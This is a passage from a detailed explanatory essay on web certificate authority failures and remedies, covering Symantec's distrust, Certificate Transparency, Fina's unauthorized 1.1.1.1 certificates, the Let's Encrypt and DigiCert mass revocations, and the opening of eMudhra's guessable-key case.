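Chrome 70 was to refuse all remaining Symantec certificates. eWeek's *Google Sets Deadline to Replace Symantec Website Certificates* gives September 13, 2018, as the date for that version. Google had wanted the oldest certificates gone by August 2017, and Mozilla had proposed late 2017. The final plan gave sites several more months to replace them, and Chrome kept accepting them in the meantime. About 15 months passed between the forum posting and the April release.

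In August 2017 Symantec agreed to sell its certificate operations to another CA, DigiCert, for $950 million and about 30% of DigiCert's common stock. DigiCert could then issue Symantec's customers replacement certificates that browsers accepted. Site owners who missed the deadlines lost visitors, and Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) was still warning owners that their sites would stop working.

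### What a set date protects

Mozilla had considered a cutoff date for Comodo in 2011, but Firefox had no code to enforce one. A cutoff mainly penalizes the CA, which immediately loses future sales, while existing customers can use their certificates until they expire.

Browser makers used this method against Entrust in late 2024, after a long record of rule breaches. By then, certificates lasted at most a little over a year, so Google could let the old ones expire without setting further deadlines, as it had for Symantec's.

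A rule that rejects only certificates issued after a cutoff date leaves all earlier ones in place, including any that the CA should never have issued. Google dealt with this in Symantec's case by giving the oldest certificates an earlier deadline. The more serious weakness is that someone who steals the CA's key can backdate a forged certificate to before the cutoff.

Firefox ran into this problem with DigiNotar. Its first update let users click past the warning for DigiNotar certificates dated before July 1, 2011, but not for later ones. Asked whether an attacker could forge the date, Veditz said the dates were probably reliable in this case, unless the attacker had made himself a signing certificate. In its final report, however, Fox-IT could not rule out backdated copies.

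A date from someone other than the CA is harder to fake. For Entrust, Chrome dated each certificate by its earliest timestamp from a Certificate Transparency log, not by the date Entrust had written on it. A thief with Entrust's keys could have backdated a certificate but would also have needed an old timestamp from a log. No one had stolen Entrust's keys, so this defence was not tested against a real attack.

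### The economics of a CA too big to remove

*Security Collapse in the HTTPS Market* (Arnbak et al., 2014) argues that these cases follow from the way the market works. Paying for a careful CA does not protect a site from a careless one, and customers can't see how well a CA protects itself. DigiNotar had passed its audits, and the public learned of a 2010 break-in at Verisign only in 2012, after US regulators told companies to inform investors about intrusions.

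When a CA fails, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. CAs disclaim liability in their contracts, and DigiNotar, with a budget of a few million dollars, could never have compensated the users of Google and Facebook. Its parent company, Vasco, survived DigiNotar's bankruptcy. A CA that would pay for only a fraction of the damage has too little reason to spend money on preventing it.

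Arnbak and colleagues found that more expensive suppliers outsold cheaper ones, even though one valid certificate is as good as another to a browser. They used two scans of the public internet, with about 1.5 million and 3 million trusted certificates. Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo held about three quarters of the market. Symantec's GeoTrust brand charged $149 for a basic certificate and outsold Gandi, a French rival that charged $16. Verisign had 63% of the market for the most expensive kind at around $1,000 each, while GoDaddy had 5% at $100. The comparison is approximate because the prices date from 2013 and the market shares from 2010.

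Their explanation is that buyers pay for other things. A large CA offers tools for managing thousands of certificates, and its name protects a manager who has to explain a security failure to shareholders. It also offers continuity, since browsers are unlikely to cut off a CA that so many sites depend on. A company that buys from the market leader for this reason makes the leader harder to remove. Breaches may help the big CAs by making customers more eager to buy from a familiar name.

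Comodo's later growth is consistent with customers preferring an authority too widely used to remove at once. By February 2015, four years after the forgeries, it had the largest share of the market, at 33.9%. But customers may have chosen it for its prices or its service instead.

Symantec's removal is evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that browsers cannot revoke trust in a major CA. Symantec was the largest commercial CA in Arnbak and colleagues' data, yet three years after they published, Google announced that it would remove Symantec. Removal had become easier by then because public logs let outsiders find bad certificates without waiting for the CA to report them, and browser makers had learned to phase out a CA by date. Browsers later removed Entrust too, so Symantec was not an isolated case.

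Other parts of the argument held up better. Symantec's customers had to do the work of replacing certificates, and its owners sold the business for nearly a billion dollars, though nobody knows what it would have sold for with a clean record. Entrust went on selling certificates by having another CA issue them. Symantec's size also still delayed its removal, because so many sites needed time to replace their certificates that Google's plan gave them more than a year from the first public complaint. Users bore the risk in the meantime.

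Google could wait before removing Symantec and Entrust because their failing was poor conduct, and no one was known to have stolen their keys. When compromised keys came to light at eMudhra in 2026, browser makers blocked its intermediates without setting a future cutoff date. A key theft at one of the largest CAs would need a response as urgent as the one to eMudhra, but it would affect a customer base the size of Symantec's. The removals of Symantec and Entrust do not show that browser makers could handle that.

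### Cancelling only what came after the theft

In *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)*, Szalachowski, Chuat and Perrig (2016) describe a revocation system for certificate authorities that are too widely used to remove at once. They observe that certificates signed before an authority's signing key is stolen are still sound, and that browsers reject them along with the forgeries only because they cannot determine which came first. PKISN would establish the order with a public log that records each certificate and the time it was logged. Browsers would accept only certificates recorded in the log.

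If someone steals a CA's key, the CA finds out when the log first recorded a certificate the CA did not mean to issue, then publishes a signed statement revoking its own certificate from that moment on. The CA's legitimacy period, as Szalachowski and colleagues call it, runs from when the log first recorded the CA's certificate until that moment. The browser checks that the log recorded each certificate in a chain during the legitimacy period of the CA that issued it. It also checks that the site's own certificate has not expired or been validly revoked.

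If a thief first misuses a key on June 10, a bank's certificate that the log recorded in May remains valid. A forgery recorded on June 12 fails, even if the thief dated it to the previous year. The backdated copies that Fox-IT feared at DigiNotar would also fail, because a copy with a different public key is a different file and would need its own log entry.

A thief could also use the stolen key to revoke the legitimate certificates of thousands of sites. PKISN therefore gives each CA a second key, which the CA stores offline and uses only once, to revoke its own certificate. This revocation states a time, and it overrides anything the thief did with the ordinary key after that time. Browser makers can also revoke a CA from a given time, and their statements take priority over all others. This matters if a CA stays silent, as DigiNotar did.

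Szalachowski and colleagues estimated the benefit of PKISN for one GoDaddy intermediate that had 139,086 valid certificates in November 2015. Ordinary revocation would have invalidated all of them. If GoDaddy had noticed a theft after a week, PKISN would have cancelled about 300, or 0.2%. This figure assumes the certificates were issued evenly over almost nine years, which is probably too favourable, because most certificates that are still valid will be recent. If they were issued evenly over three years instead, a week's worth would be just under 900, still less than 1%.

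The calculation depends on finding the first forgery. A thief who starts with a certificate for an obscure company may go unnoticed for months. If the CA then revokes only certificates issued from the first forgery it recognizes onward, earlier forgeries stay valid. Site owners and CAs would have to watch the log closely, and the longer a theft goes undetected, the more legitimate certificates have to be cancelled with the forgeries.

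The log becomes another thing that everyone depends on. Szalachowski and colleagues assume that it is almost always available and rely on independent monitors to catch it if it shows different records to different people. An attacker who controlled both the log and a CA's key could revoke legitimate certificates and have the log ignore the CA's attempts to undo this. Monitors might expose the attacker, but they could not force the log to accept the CA's statement. The design also assumes a single log, and Szalachowski and colleagues left coordinating several logs for later work.

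The CA's customers would still have to move eventually. Once a CA has revoked its own certificate, it can no longer revoke its customers' certificates, so Szalachowski and colleagues recommend replacing those within days or weeks. After a theft at a CA the size of Comodo, most of its customers would then still have working sites while they looked for another CA.

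## The unauthorized Fina certificates of 2025

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs in which anyone can look up the certificates that CAs have issued. According to Zeltser's *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*, Google proposed it in 2012, the year after the DigiNotar breach, and Chrome was enforcing it by 2018. In September 2025, people searching the logs found that Fina, a small Croatian CA, had signed certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a DNS service that millions of devices use. Cloudflare, which runs the service, had not authorized the certificates. Fina issued the first one in February 2024, a year and a half before anyone reported them.

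### How a certificate gets into the logs

A CA first prepares a pre-certificate. It has the same contents as the planned certificate, but browsers do not accept it. The CA sends the pre-certificate to several logs run by independent organizations. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, which records when the pre-certificate arrived and commits the log's operator to publishing it within a fixed period, typically 24 hours. The CA usually copies the timestamps into the final certificate before signing it.

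The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure built from hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different hash. If a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D, it hashes each one, then hashes the results for A and B together and does the same for C and D. It hashes those two values together to get a single top hash, which the operator signs and publishes as the tree head.

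To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone who has C can hash it, combine that hash with the two supplied values, and check that the result matches the tree head. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing only about 30 hashes for a billion certificates.

The tree also makes deletions detectable. If four more certificates arrive, the new top hash combines the old one with a hash computed from the four additions. An operator who has only added entries can supply that second hash, and anyone who kept the old tree head can check that the two hashes together give the new one. If the operator had removed or altered B, the check would fail. This works only if someone has kept the old tree head and makes the comparison.

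Browsers give CAs a reason to use the logs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* reports that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave all enforce CT. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require a certificate to have two timestamps, or three if it is valid for more than 180 days, from at least two log operators. CAs sometimes break this rule by accident. agwa.name's *CAs are issuing broken certificates again* describes a week in which 16 CAs made mistakes while switching to new logs and issued certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected.

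The last step is monitoring. A monitor downloads new entries from the logs and picks out the ones that contain a particular name, and the owner of the name decides whether each certificate is legitimate. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the logs gained about 6 million records a day in 2018 and 15 million a day in 2022. Few website owners want to process that much data themselves, so many rely on a monitor that someone else runs.

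### What the logs prevent and what they only reveal

CT stops attackers from using a secret certificate against people whose browsers enforce CT. An intruder who wanted to repeat the DigiNotar attack on Chrome users today would first have to submit the forged google.com certificate to public logs. Some attackers may give up rather than do this, but nobody knows how many (Unmitigated Risk, 2025).

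CT does not stop a CA from signing a certificate it should not sign, and a browser accepts a forgery with valid timestamps as readily as a genuine certificate. *SoK* (2023), a survey of log-based transparency systems, explains that CT is designed to expose forgeries, on the assumption that nobody can prevent them all. A forgery is usable as soon as it has its timestamps, but the logs may take another day to publish it. The owner then has to notice it, the CA has to revoke it, and browsers have to receive the revocation. An attacker who needs the certificate for only one afternoon may finish before any of this happens.

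Preventing unauthorized certificates depends on the checks a CA makes before it signs. Since 2017, for example, CAs have had to check whether a domain's owner has published a DNS record naming the CAs that may sign for it. The record can stop a careful CA from making a mistake, but it has no effect if the CA skips the check.

A dishonest log operator can also weaken CT. He can issue a timestamp and never publish the certificate, or show monitors one version of the log and everyone else another. Each version is internally consistent, so people can detect the deception only by comparing their tree heads. Browsers do not catch either trick, because they check the signature on a timestamp without requesting proof that the log includes the certificate. Such a request would reveal to the operator which site the user was visiting. The two-operator rule helps, since an attacker would have to corrupt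 both operators to hide a forgery from a monitor that reads every log.

*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* tests how much CT depends on honest logs by modeling it in Tamarin, a program that searches models of security protocols for attacks and can prove that a model has none. CT identifies the CA responsible for any forgery that the monitor checks, as long as the logs and the monitor are honest. Tamarin found an attack in which a corrupt CA escapes blame when a log is dishonest.

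Chrome has a partial remedy. Users who opt in send Google a random selection of the certificates they encounter, along with their timestamps, and Google checks that the logs published them. In the model, this removes the need to trust the logs, while a rival proposal in which participants compare tree heads with each other does not. But these users reveal some of their browsing history to Google, and the guarantee depends on Google checking honestly.

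### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

A device cannot use DNS to find its own DNS service, so someone has to enter the service's numerical address in the device's settings. When that device sends encrypted queries to 1.1.1.1, it checks for a certificate issued for the address itself.

An attacker who had such a certificate, its private key and control of the traffic could pose as Cloudflare's service. He could see which sites a person looked up and answer with the addresses of his own servers. To pass as a bank's HTTPS site, his server would also need a forged certificate for the bank, so Unmitigated Risk goes too far when it describes the result as control of the victim's secure web sessions.

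Microsoft's root store included Fina's root certificate by default, but those of Android, Apple, Mozilla and Chrome did not. Edge and other Windows programs that use Microsoft's store were therefore exposed. Mainstream browsers typically contact Cloudflare's encrypted DNS by the name cloudflare-dns.com, so they would have rejected a certificate that listed only the IP address 1.1.1.1. Programs that connect directly to that address would have accepted the certificate if they trusted Fina.

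Unmitigated Risk counted only about 201 unexpired certificates from the Fina intermediate that signed the certificates still valid in September, less than 0.00002% of the total. Microsoft's program rules require a CA to provide broad value to Windows customers and the internet, and Unmitigated Risk argues that Fina did not. The European Union lists Fina as qualified to issue a special type of website certificate. Unmitigated Risk warns that EU law could oblige every browser to trust CAs on that list, including browsers whose makers had left Fina out.

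Cloudflare lists twelve one-year certificates for 1.1.1.1, issued between February 18, 2024, and August 26, 2025. Fina revoked five within about half an hour and four others after roughly three to six weeks. The remaining three were still valid at the start of September 2025, and one had been valid since May 24. Fina had therefore returned to nine of the certificates to revoke them without ending the practice that produced them.

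The certificates' long validity added to the risk. Let's Encrypt limits certificates for numerical addresses to about six days, and Google's CA limits them to ten. Under a ten-day limit, only the certificate from August 26 would still have been valid when the public reports began.

The first report appeared on the discussion site Hacker News on September 1. Over the next two days Cloudflare received two more through its program for reporting security flaws, but its staff misjudged both. On September 3 Zhang (2025) listed the three valid certificates on a Mozilla mailing list in *Incident Report*. About five hours later, Cloudflare confirmed there that it had not authorized them. By then Cloudflare had also answered a report on a separate mailing list about CT and contacted Fina and Microsoft. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it, and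 Fina revoked them the next morning.

### Fina's explanation

Perincic gave the company's account in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, posted in Mozilla's public incident tracker. Fina said it had issued the certificates to test its live system and that staff had entered the address by mistake. It also said that the private keys had never left its controlled environment and that it had destroyed them.

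The certificates were consistent with this account. They also contained names such as test1.hr, most of them unregistered, and the one that Cloudflare reproduced was issued to a fictional company called TEST D.D. But Cloudflare could not verify what had happened to the keys. It found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates against its users, and no sign in historical routing records that traffic meant for 1.1.1.1 had been diverted. It probably could not have detected an attacker on the path between a user and Cloudflare, so it could not rule out small-scale interception.

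Fina's full report counted thirteen certificates because it included one for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle. Fina's policy had allowed internal test certificates since June 2019 without defining which names or addresses staff could put in them or how soon they had to revoke them. Its routine reviews sampled customers' certificates but not the test certificates. It also issued certificates without linting, an automated check for technical errors and rule violations, because it had trouble setting up the software. Yearly audits had not stopped any of these practices.

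Other participants were not satisfied. One objected that the report gave immediate causes without explaining why the process was so poorly defined, and Perincic then cited staff turnover. By September 5, outsiders had found more faulty Fina certificates in public databases, including some for private network addresses and others for names containing spaces. Two weeks later, Fina had not revoked them. Perincic explained that the investigation had begun with 1.1.1.1 and 2.2.2.2 because those seemed the most serious.

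The Croatian regulator asked for a new external audit, and Fina hired TayllorCox, a Prague firm that had not audited it before. Fina received the audit report on February 10, 2026, and soon after said it had completed all its planned measures. By late March it had not filed the closure report that formally ends such a case, and another participant reminded it to do so.

Mozilla could not demand any of these answers because Fina had never been in its root program. It had only told Fina that a public report would be very useful. In March 2026, *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation* (Goodley, 2026) proposed requiring such reports from every CA in Microsoft's program from April, even for minor incidents.

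### Why Cloudflare missed the certificates

Cloudflare runs its own CT logs and a monitor that alerts customers to new certificates for their domains. It gave three reasons for missing the certificates for its own address. The alert system did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare had no adequate way to filter suspicious certificates from the huge number it orders itself, and its staff could not review them all by hand. Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had also not turned them on for all its domains.

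A log entry does not show whether the owner of a name agreed to the certificate, so CT exposes a forgery only when someone who knows which certificates the owner approved also checks the log. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* has to assume that the owner tells the monitor which certificates it approved, because otherwise the monitor has no basis for calling a certificate forged. Cloudflare knew which certificates it had ordered but was not watching for others. Zhang had found the certificates but could only infer that they were unauthorized, from the fact that 1.1.1.1 is well known as Cloudflare's address.

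An outsider could make that inference about 1.1.1.1 because the address is famous. Few people would have questioned a certificate for an unknown company, just as the DigiNotar investigators could not have picked out a forgery in the name of an ordinary Dutch firm. Even the certificate for Oracle's address attracted public attention only after Zhang's post, when people were already searching Fina's records.

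Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most DNS software accepts certificates that no log has recorded. Fina could have tested its system without logging the certificates, and that software would still have accepted them. Fina told Cloudflare that the certificates had appeared in the logs because of the error in entering the addresses. Cloudflare replied that the error was signing for an address without the owner's permission, not publishing the certificates.

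After the incident, Cloudflare searched the logs for all its names and found no other unauthorized certificates. Such a search cannot find a certificate that a CA never logged. Fina had 33 valid unlogged certificates, all of a type meant for payment services, though nobody has suggested that any of them contained Cloudflare's names.

Part of this gap has since closed. DigiCert's *Logging public TLS/SSL certificates in to public CT logs* states that the company has logged every publicly trusted website certificate, including tests, since June 1, 2026, because Chrome's root program now requires it. That rule applies to CAs that want Chrome to trust them, so it would not have bound Fina in 2025. Microsoft plans to maintain its own list of approved logs, but Goodley gave no date.

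### How reliable the monitors are

An owner who does watch may still get incomplete results. Sun and colleagues cite earlier experiments with 6,000 randomly chosen domains, in which none of the well-known monitors tested returned every relevant certificate for every domain. The results omitted between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) had warned in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* that owners may overlook forgeries if monitors leave certificates out.

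An attacker who knows what causes such a gap can exploit it. Entrust's search service was case-sensitive when Sun and colleagues tested it. A forged certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would have been in the public log, but the owner would not have found it by searching for "www.facebook.com", although browsers treat the two names as the same.

CT has procedures for checking CAs and logs, but Sun and colleagues found none for checking monitors. They proposed a program called a watcher, which sends the same query to several monitors, combines the answers into a reference list, and reports what each monitor left out. In a 52-day trial and follow-up experiments, they compared six monitors on about 6,000 domains and 8.26 million certificates, and found 14 potential flaws in design or implementation.

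The trial took place in early 2020, and Sun and colleagues reported the flaws to the operators, so current monitors may do better. The method cannot detect a certificate that every monitor misses. A domain owner can run a small version for its own names with few resources, but still has to supply the list of certificates it ordered.

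## Mass revocations at Let's Encrypt and DigiCert

Let's Encrypt in 2020 and DigiCert in 2024 each found an error in their own software and reported it publicly. Neither had been attacked, but industry rules required them to revoke every affected certificate within days or hours. Let's Encrypt had about three million to revoke and DigiCert about 83,000. The rightful owners probably held most of these certificates, but revoking them on time would have broken many unrelated sites at once.

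### The rechecking bug at Let's Encrypt

The bug concerned Certification Authority Authorization (CAA) records, the DNS records in which owners name the CAs that may issue certificates for their domains. A CA must check a domain's record within the eight hours before it issues a certificate, because the owner may have changed it.

Let's Encrypt checked a domain's CAA record when it first confirmed that a customer controlled the domain. It relied on that confirmation for 30 days, but had to check the CAA record again if the customer came back after more than eight hours. According to *Let's Encrypt* (2020), an incident report that its engineer jsha filed in Mozilla's public tracker, the software mishandled this second check for requests with several names. If ten names needed rechecking, it picked one and checked it ten times. Let's Encrypt might therefore still sign for a domain for another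 30 days after the owner had forbidden it.

The programmers had made a common mistake in the Go language. Their code stored references to a variable that changed on each pass through a loop, so every entry ended up with the same value. One automated test checked only the number of entries, and another used a request with only one name.

The faulty code had been running since August 2019. On February 18, 2020, a user reported odd error messages, and staff concluded that only the messages were wrong. An engineer fixing the messages found the real bug on February 29. Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates two minutes after confirming the bug and resumed with a fix about two hours later.

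The bug affected 3,048,289 of Let's Encrypt's roughly 116 million active certificates, or 2.6%. About a million of them covered the same set of names as others on the list. The danger was small, because a certificate could go to the wrong person only after an unlikely series of events. A customer first had to obtain a legitimate certificate for several domains. The owner of one of those domains then had to add a CAA record that excluded Let's Encrypt, and the customer had to return within the 30 days and have the software recheck a different name. Let's Encrypt found such records for 443 of the names, but could not tell whether the records had existed when it issued the certificates.

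### The certificates Let's Encrypt left in force

The rules gave Let's Encrypt five days to revoke the certificates, until 03:00 UTC on March 5. Its executive director, Josh Aas, asked for an exemption in a separate *Let's Encrypt* report, posting as jaas. Mozilla replied that it grants none. A CA that expects revocation to do more harm than good has to decide for itself whether to miss the deadline, and it has to justify that decision in public.

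On the last day, Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke the 1,706,505 certificates it was confident customers had replaced and 445 that covered names whose CAA records excluded it (*2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug*, 2020). By the deadline it had revoked slightly more, 1,711,396, or 56% of the affected certificates. It left the other 1,336,893 in force. Internet scans showed that about two thirds of these were still in use, and Let's Encrypt did not know the status of the rest.

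Let's Encrypt argued that revoking certificates in active use would have made the web less safe. People who saw an error page would search for a way around it, and the top Google result for Firefox's message explained how to turn revocation checks off. Few would turn them back on. Chrome had stopped checking revocation through OCSP years earlier, so many visitors might have seen no error at all. That reduces the harm Let's Encrypt was trying to avoid, but also the protection revocation would have given.

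After the deadline, Let's Encrypt scanned twice a week for replaced certificates and revoked those it found. The number left fell from about a million in early March to 124,940 on May 4. The last ones were gone by May 29, because Let's Encrypt's certificates expire after 90 days.

### The missing underscore at DigiCert

DigiCert's error affected its check that a customer controls a domain, so the rules allowed 24 hours for revocation instead of five days. In one version of the check, DigiCert gave the customer a random value, such as k7x2, and the customer showed control of foo.example.com by creating a DNS record at _k7x2.foo.example.com that pointed to DigiCert. The rules require the underscore, but from August 2019 one part of DigiCert's system left it out.

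DigiCert (2024) told customers that the underscore keeps the random name from matching a real one, and that the odds of a match were practically negligible. A commenter on Rowley's incident report *DigiCert* gave a more serious reason for the underscore. Some services let anyone create a subdomain under a shared domain and point it anywhere. These services can stop users from passing a CA's check by refusing names that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, an attacker could ask DigiCert for a certificate for the shared domain, register the random value as his own subdomain, and pass as the owner of the whole domain. The low odds of an accidental match would not protect the service, because DigiCert tells the applicant the value.

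DigiCert fixed the error by accident in June 2024, while simplifying its software. A researcher noticed the change and began asking about it on July 3. Staff called it trivial and asked for the serial numbers of faulty certificates. The company did not review the old code until July 27. Jeremy Rowley, who led the compliance team, blamed himself for not investigating properly and resigned.

DigiCert counted 83,267 affected certificates, held by 6,807 customers. It had not recorded which checks included the underscore, so the count included some certificates it had issued correctly. At 22:36 UTC on July 29, it warned customers that it would revoke the certificates in 24 hours. Critics objected that it had started the 24-hour period too late, since it had publicly reported the error 20 hours earlier.

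DigiCert could have revoked the entire list in about an hour and a half, but its customers needed much longer to install replacements. Telecommunications, cloud and healthcare companies told DigiCert that critical services would fail. Many customers did not see the emailed warning in time, and some mistook it for phishing.

### The Alegeus court order

Alegeus Technologies runs a payment platform for employee health benefits in the United States. *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) quotes the company telling the court that it had to coordinate the certificate change with hundreds of clients. Its contracts generally promised those clients much more than 24 hours' notice.

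On July 30 Alegeus sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract. heise's *DigiCert* reports that Alegeus obtained a temporary restraining order postponing the replacement of its certificates for up to seven days. The court granted the order less than four hours before DigiCert's deadline. Within an hour, DigiCert decided to delay revocation for all its customers by up to 120 hours.

DigiCert has given two explanations for delaying revocation for all customers. Its timeline places the decision after talks with root programs about critical infrastructure, but it later said that an exception for one customer had led many others to ask for the same. Rowley's second *DigiCert* report (2024), on the delay, describes an attempt to separate customers in exceptional circumstances from the rest. The requests overwhelmed the staff, and on August 1 DigiCert stopped sorting them and gave every customer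 until August 3. It revoked the last of the website certificates that day.

A judge considering a temporary restraining order weighs the harm to each side, the likely outcome of the case and the public interest. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) summarizes the argument for the order against DigiCert, which was that millions of consumers could lose access to their healthcare accounts, while delaying revocation by a week would not harm DigiCert. According to the Forum's slides, however, the industry's rules require customers to accept immediate revocation, and the court had not seen all the contract documents. The slides also acknowledge that someone needed to explain to the court how revocation benefits the public.

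Alegeus and DigiCert settled within days, so no court decided whether a customer's contract can override the revocation rules. The slides call such orders an existential threat. They suggest requiring CAs to oppose them and publishing the names of customers who seek them.

### Whether the deadline should bend

A strict revocation deadline protects website visitors, who have no way of knowing that a certificate is unsound. Delay puts these visitors at risk of a deception they may never discover, while revoking on time harms the CA's own customers, who can call its staff or go to court. A CA will therefore hear far more from the people revocation hurts than from those it protects.

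The case for delay is still serious. A reader of *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* pointed out that by suing, Alegeus had confirmed that its certificates were authorized. Revoking them would have disrupted healthcare payments without removing a forged certificate. This is a good argument for sparing Alegeus, but DigiCert would have needed equally reliable confirmation from thousands of other customers within a day. In *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, on a Mozilla mailing list, Ladd (2024) doubted that revoking so many certificates in 24 hours was realistic.

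Customers also need to be able to replace certificates quickly for their own protection. If someone publishes the private key for a company's certificate, the company can't wait for its contractual notice period to run out.

Chrome's root program told DigiCert that the program had no authority to waive the rules and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. Mozilla had taken much the same position in 2020. Both left the decision to a certificate authority, which needs the goodwill of its customers and of browser makers. DigiCert had good reason to fear the consequences of revoking late, since a month earlier Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting Entrust, partly because of such delays. One critic concluded that DigiCert should have revoked the certificates before telling customers. That would have prevented the lawsuit but cut off critical services without warning.

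Let's Encrypt had a stronger case than DigiCert for delaying revocation. Its error was less likely to have produced a forgery, and it could identify the 445 certificates of most concern and revoke them on time. DigiCert could not tell from its records which certificates were dangerous, so a delay for one customer left them all in force.

Ryan Dickson of Chrome's root program suggested that a CA could avoid some of these revocations by checking each domain with several independent methods before signing a certificate. If one method later turned out to be faulty, the others would still show that the customer controlled the domain. DigiCert liked the idea but declined to commit to it formally, because it would not help customers replace certificates faster.

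### How Let's Encrypt became the largest authority

Let's Encrypt has grown considerably since the 2020 bug. On September 10, 2026, the web survey service W3Techs (2026) put Let's Encrypt's share at 67.5% of the websites whose CA it could identify. GlobalSign was second with 21.8%, and Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, had 4.9%.

Other measures give lower figures. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) cites public log data from June in which Let's Encrypt issued 54.5% of new certificates. In February, W3Techs found Let's Encrypt on 24.4% of the 1,000 busiest sites, compared with 47.3% for GlobalSign.

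Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit that issued its first certificate in 2015 and has never charged for one, which removed one obstacle for small sites. Site owners also no longer have to request and install each certificate by hand, because a program on the web server sends the request, completes the domain check, installs the certificate and later renews it. The program uses a protocol called ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment), which is now an internet standard, as APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) notes. A hosting company can use ACME to provide certificates for every site it runs without billing or instructing each customer.

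Let's Encrypt grew quickly from the start. Its share of domains with encryption rose from 4.87% in May 2016 to 36.68% in November 2017, according to figures relayed in *21st November 2017* (Willison, 2017). Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, gives a total of more than 700 million websites. He adds that only 39% of page loads on the internet were encrypted when Let's Encrypt started, and that the figure is now above 95% in many parts of the world. Many Let's Encrypt customers were new to encryption rather than switching from another CA.

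If a bug today affected the same proportion of Let's Encrypt's sites as a 2020 bug did of its certificates, about 18 million sites would need new certificates.

### Making replacement routine

DigiCert said its customers could not meet the deadline mainly because they lacked automation. Most of Let's Encrypt's customers have software that can replace a certificate automatically, but it normally runs on a schedule and does not detect when the CA is about to revoke a certificate that has two months left. In 2020 Let's Encrypt concluded that CAs needed a way to signal upcoming revocations to this software.

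ACME Renewal Information (ARI) was developed to help customers replace certificates before a mass revocation. The customer's software regularly checks with the CA for when to renew each certificate, and the CA replies with a suggested period, normally shortly before the certificate expires. Before a mass revocation, the CA can move that period forward to the present, and the software will fetch a replacement the next time it checks, without anyone having to read an email.

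In May 2026, Let's Encrypt used ARI to tell its customers' software to renew site certificates at once. It had found that two of its intermediates lacked a field that the rules had required since June 2025. *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) explains that Let's Encrypt had to revoke and reissue those intermediates. The site certificates complied with the rules, but some might no longer work with older software unless their owners also installed a new intermediate.

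Only software that supports ARI receives the signal. In a support thread, *Gmail opportunistic TLS distrusting LE-issued certificate*, a volunteer suggested that the May incident had caused one user's mail problems. The user was running version 4.0 of Certbot, a common ACME program that didn't support ARI until version 4.1.

DigiCert did not support ARI in 2024, and adding it was the only action item in its report on the delay. The report first gave the due date as January 2038, and DigiCert later corrected it to December 2024. Critics pointed out that ARI would not help customers who still installed certificates by hand.

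The shorter certificate lifetimes that the CA/Browser Forum adopted in 2025 pressure those customers to automate, because someone who has to replace a certificate every few weeks is unlikely to keep doing it by hand. The 24-hour rule also exempts the shortest-lived certificates.

### Surviving an outage at the authority

The shorter a certificate's lifetime, the more often its owner needs the CA to be working. Suppose a site's software renews each certificate when a third of its lifetime remains. If the CA stops issuing, a 90-day certificate will have at least 30 days left. The minimum is about 16 days for a 47-day certificate, the longest the rules will allow from 2029, and two days for a six-day certificate. After six days without service, every six-day certificate from that CA would have expired.

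Let's Encrypt's outage in May 2026 was far shorter. Let's Encrypt stopped all issuance at 18:37 UTC on May 8 and had resumed by 21:03, according to a copy of its status updates in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026). The hosting company MODX Cloud told its customers in *Let's Encrypt Suspends Issuance* (2026) that they could not add certificates during the outage. Let's Encrypt recovered quickly because it could go back to issuing from its older root, which browsers still trusted.

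Extra safety checks can cause outages too. After the 2020 bug, Let's Encrypt added a daily comparison of its logs to confirm that it had checked CAA records. When one of its data centers went down for maintenance, the process that copied logs for this comparison stalled and halted issuance. Let's Encrypt switched the copying off and redesigned it.

A site owner can prepare for a longer outage by setting up a second CA. Because ACME is a shared standard, the site's software may need little more than the second CA's address and an account there. If the site uses a CAA record, the owner also has to list the second CA in it, because a CA that isn't listed must refuse the request. The owner should test the setup by obtaining a certificate from the second CA before one is needed.

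A second CA would have done little for DigiCert's customers in 2024, because DigiCert could still issue replacements and the difficulty was installing them. A backup CA is more useful when the first CA goes offline or browsers stop trusting it. Even then, the backup can fail if too many sites have chosen the same one. Let's Encrypt issues ten million certificates on some days, and a long outage there could send much of that demand to a few other CAs within weeks.

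## The guessable eMudhra keys of 2026

eMudhra, a CA in Bengaluru that sells website certificates under the emSign brand, made a mistake in creating its own signing keys, whereas Let's Encrypt and DigiCert had made mistakes in checking their customers. As a result, anyone could work out the private keys of eight of eMudhra's intermediates from their public certificates. Six of these were intended for websites, so anyone could use their keys to sign a certificate for any site without breaking into the CA, as the intruder at DigiNotar had to do.

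A security researcher using the name Wayne reported the flaw on October 17, 2026, about 17 months after the certificates appeared. The main browser makers blocked the intermediates within three days, but much other software still accepted them at the end of the month.

### Recovering a key from its certificate

The eight keys used elliptic-curve cryptography. An elliptic curve, in this setting, is a very large set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Everyone who uses the same curve starts from the same published point, G. The private key is a secret whole number, d, and the public key is the point Q that results from adding up d copies of G:

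Q = dG

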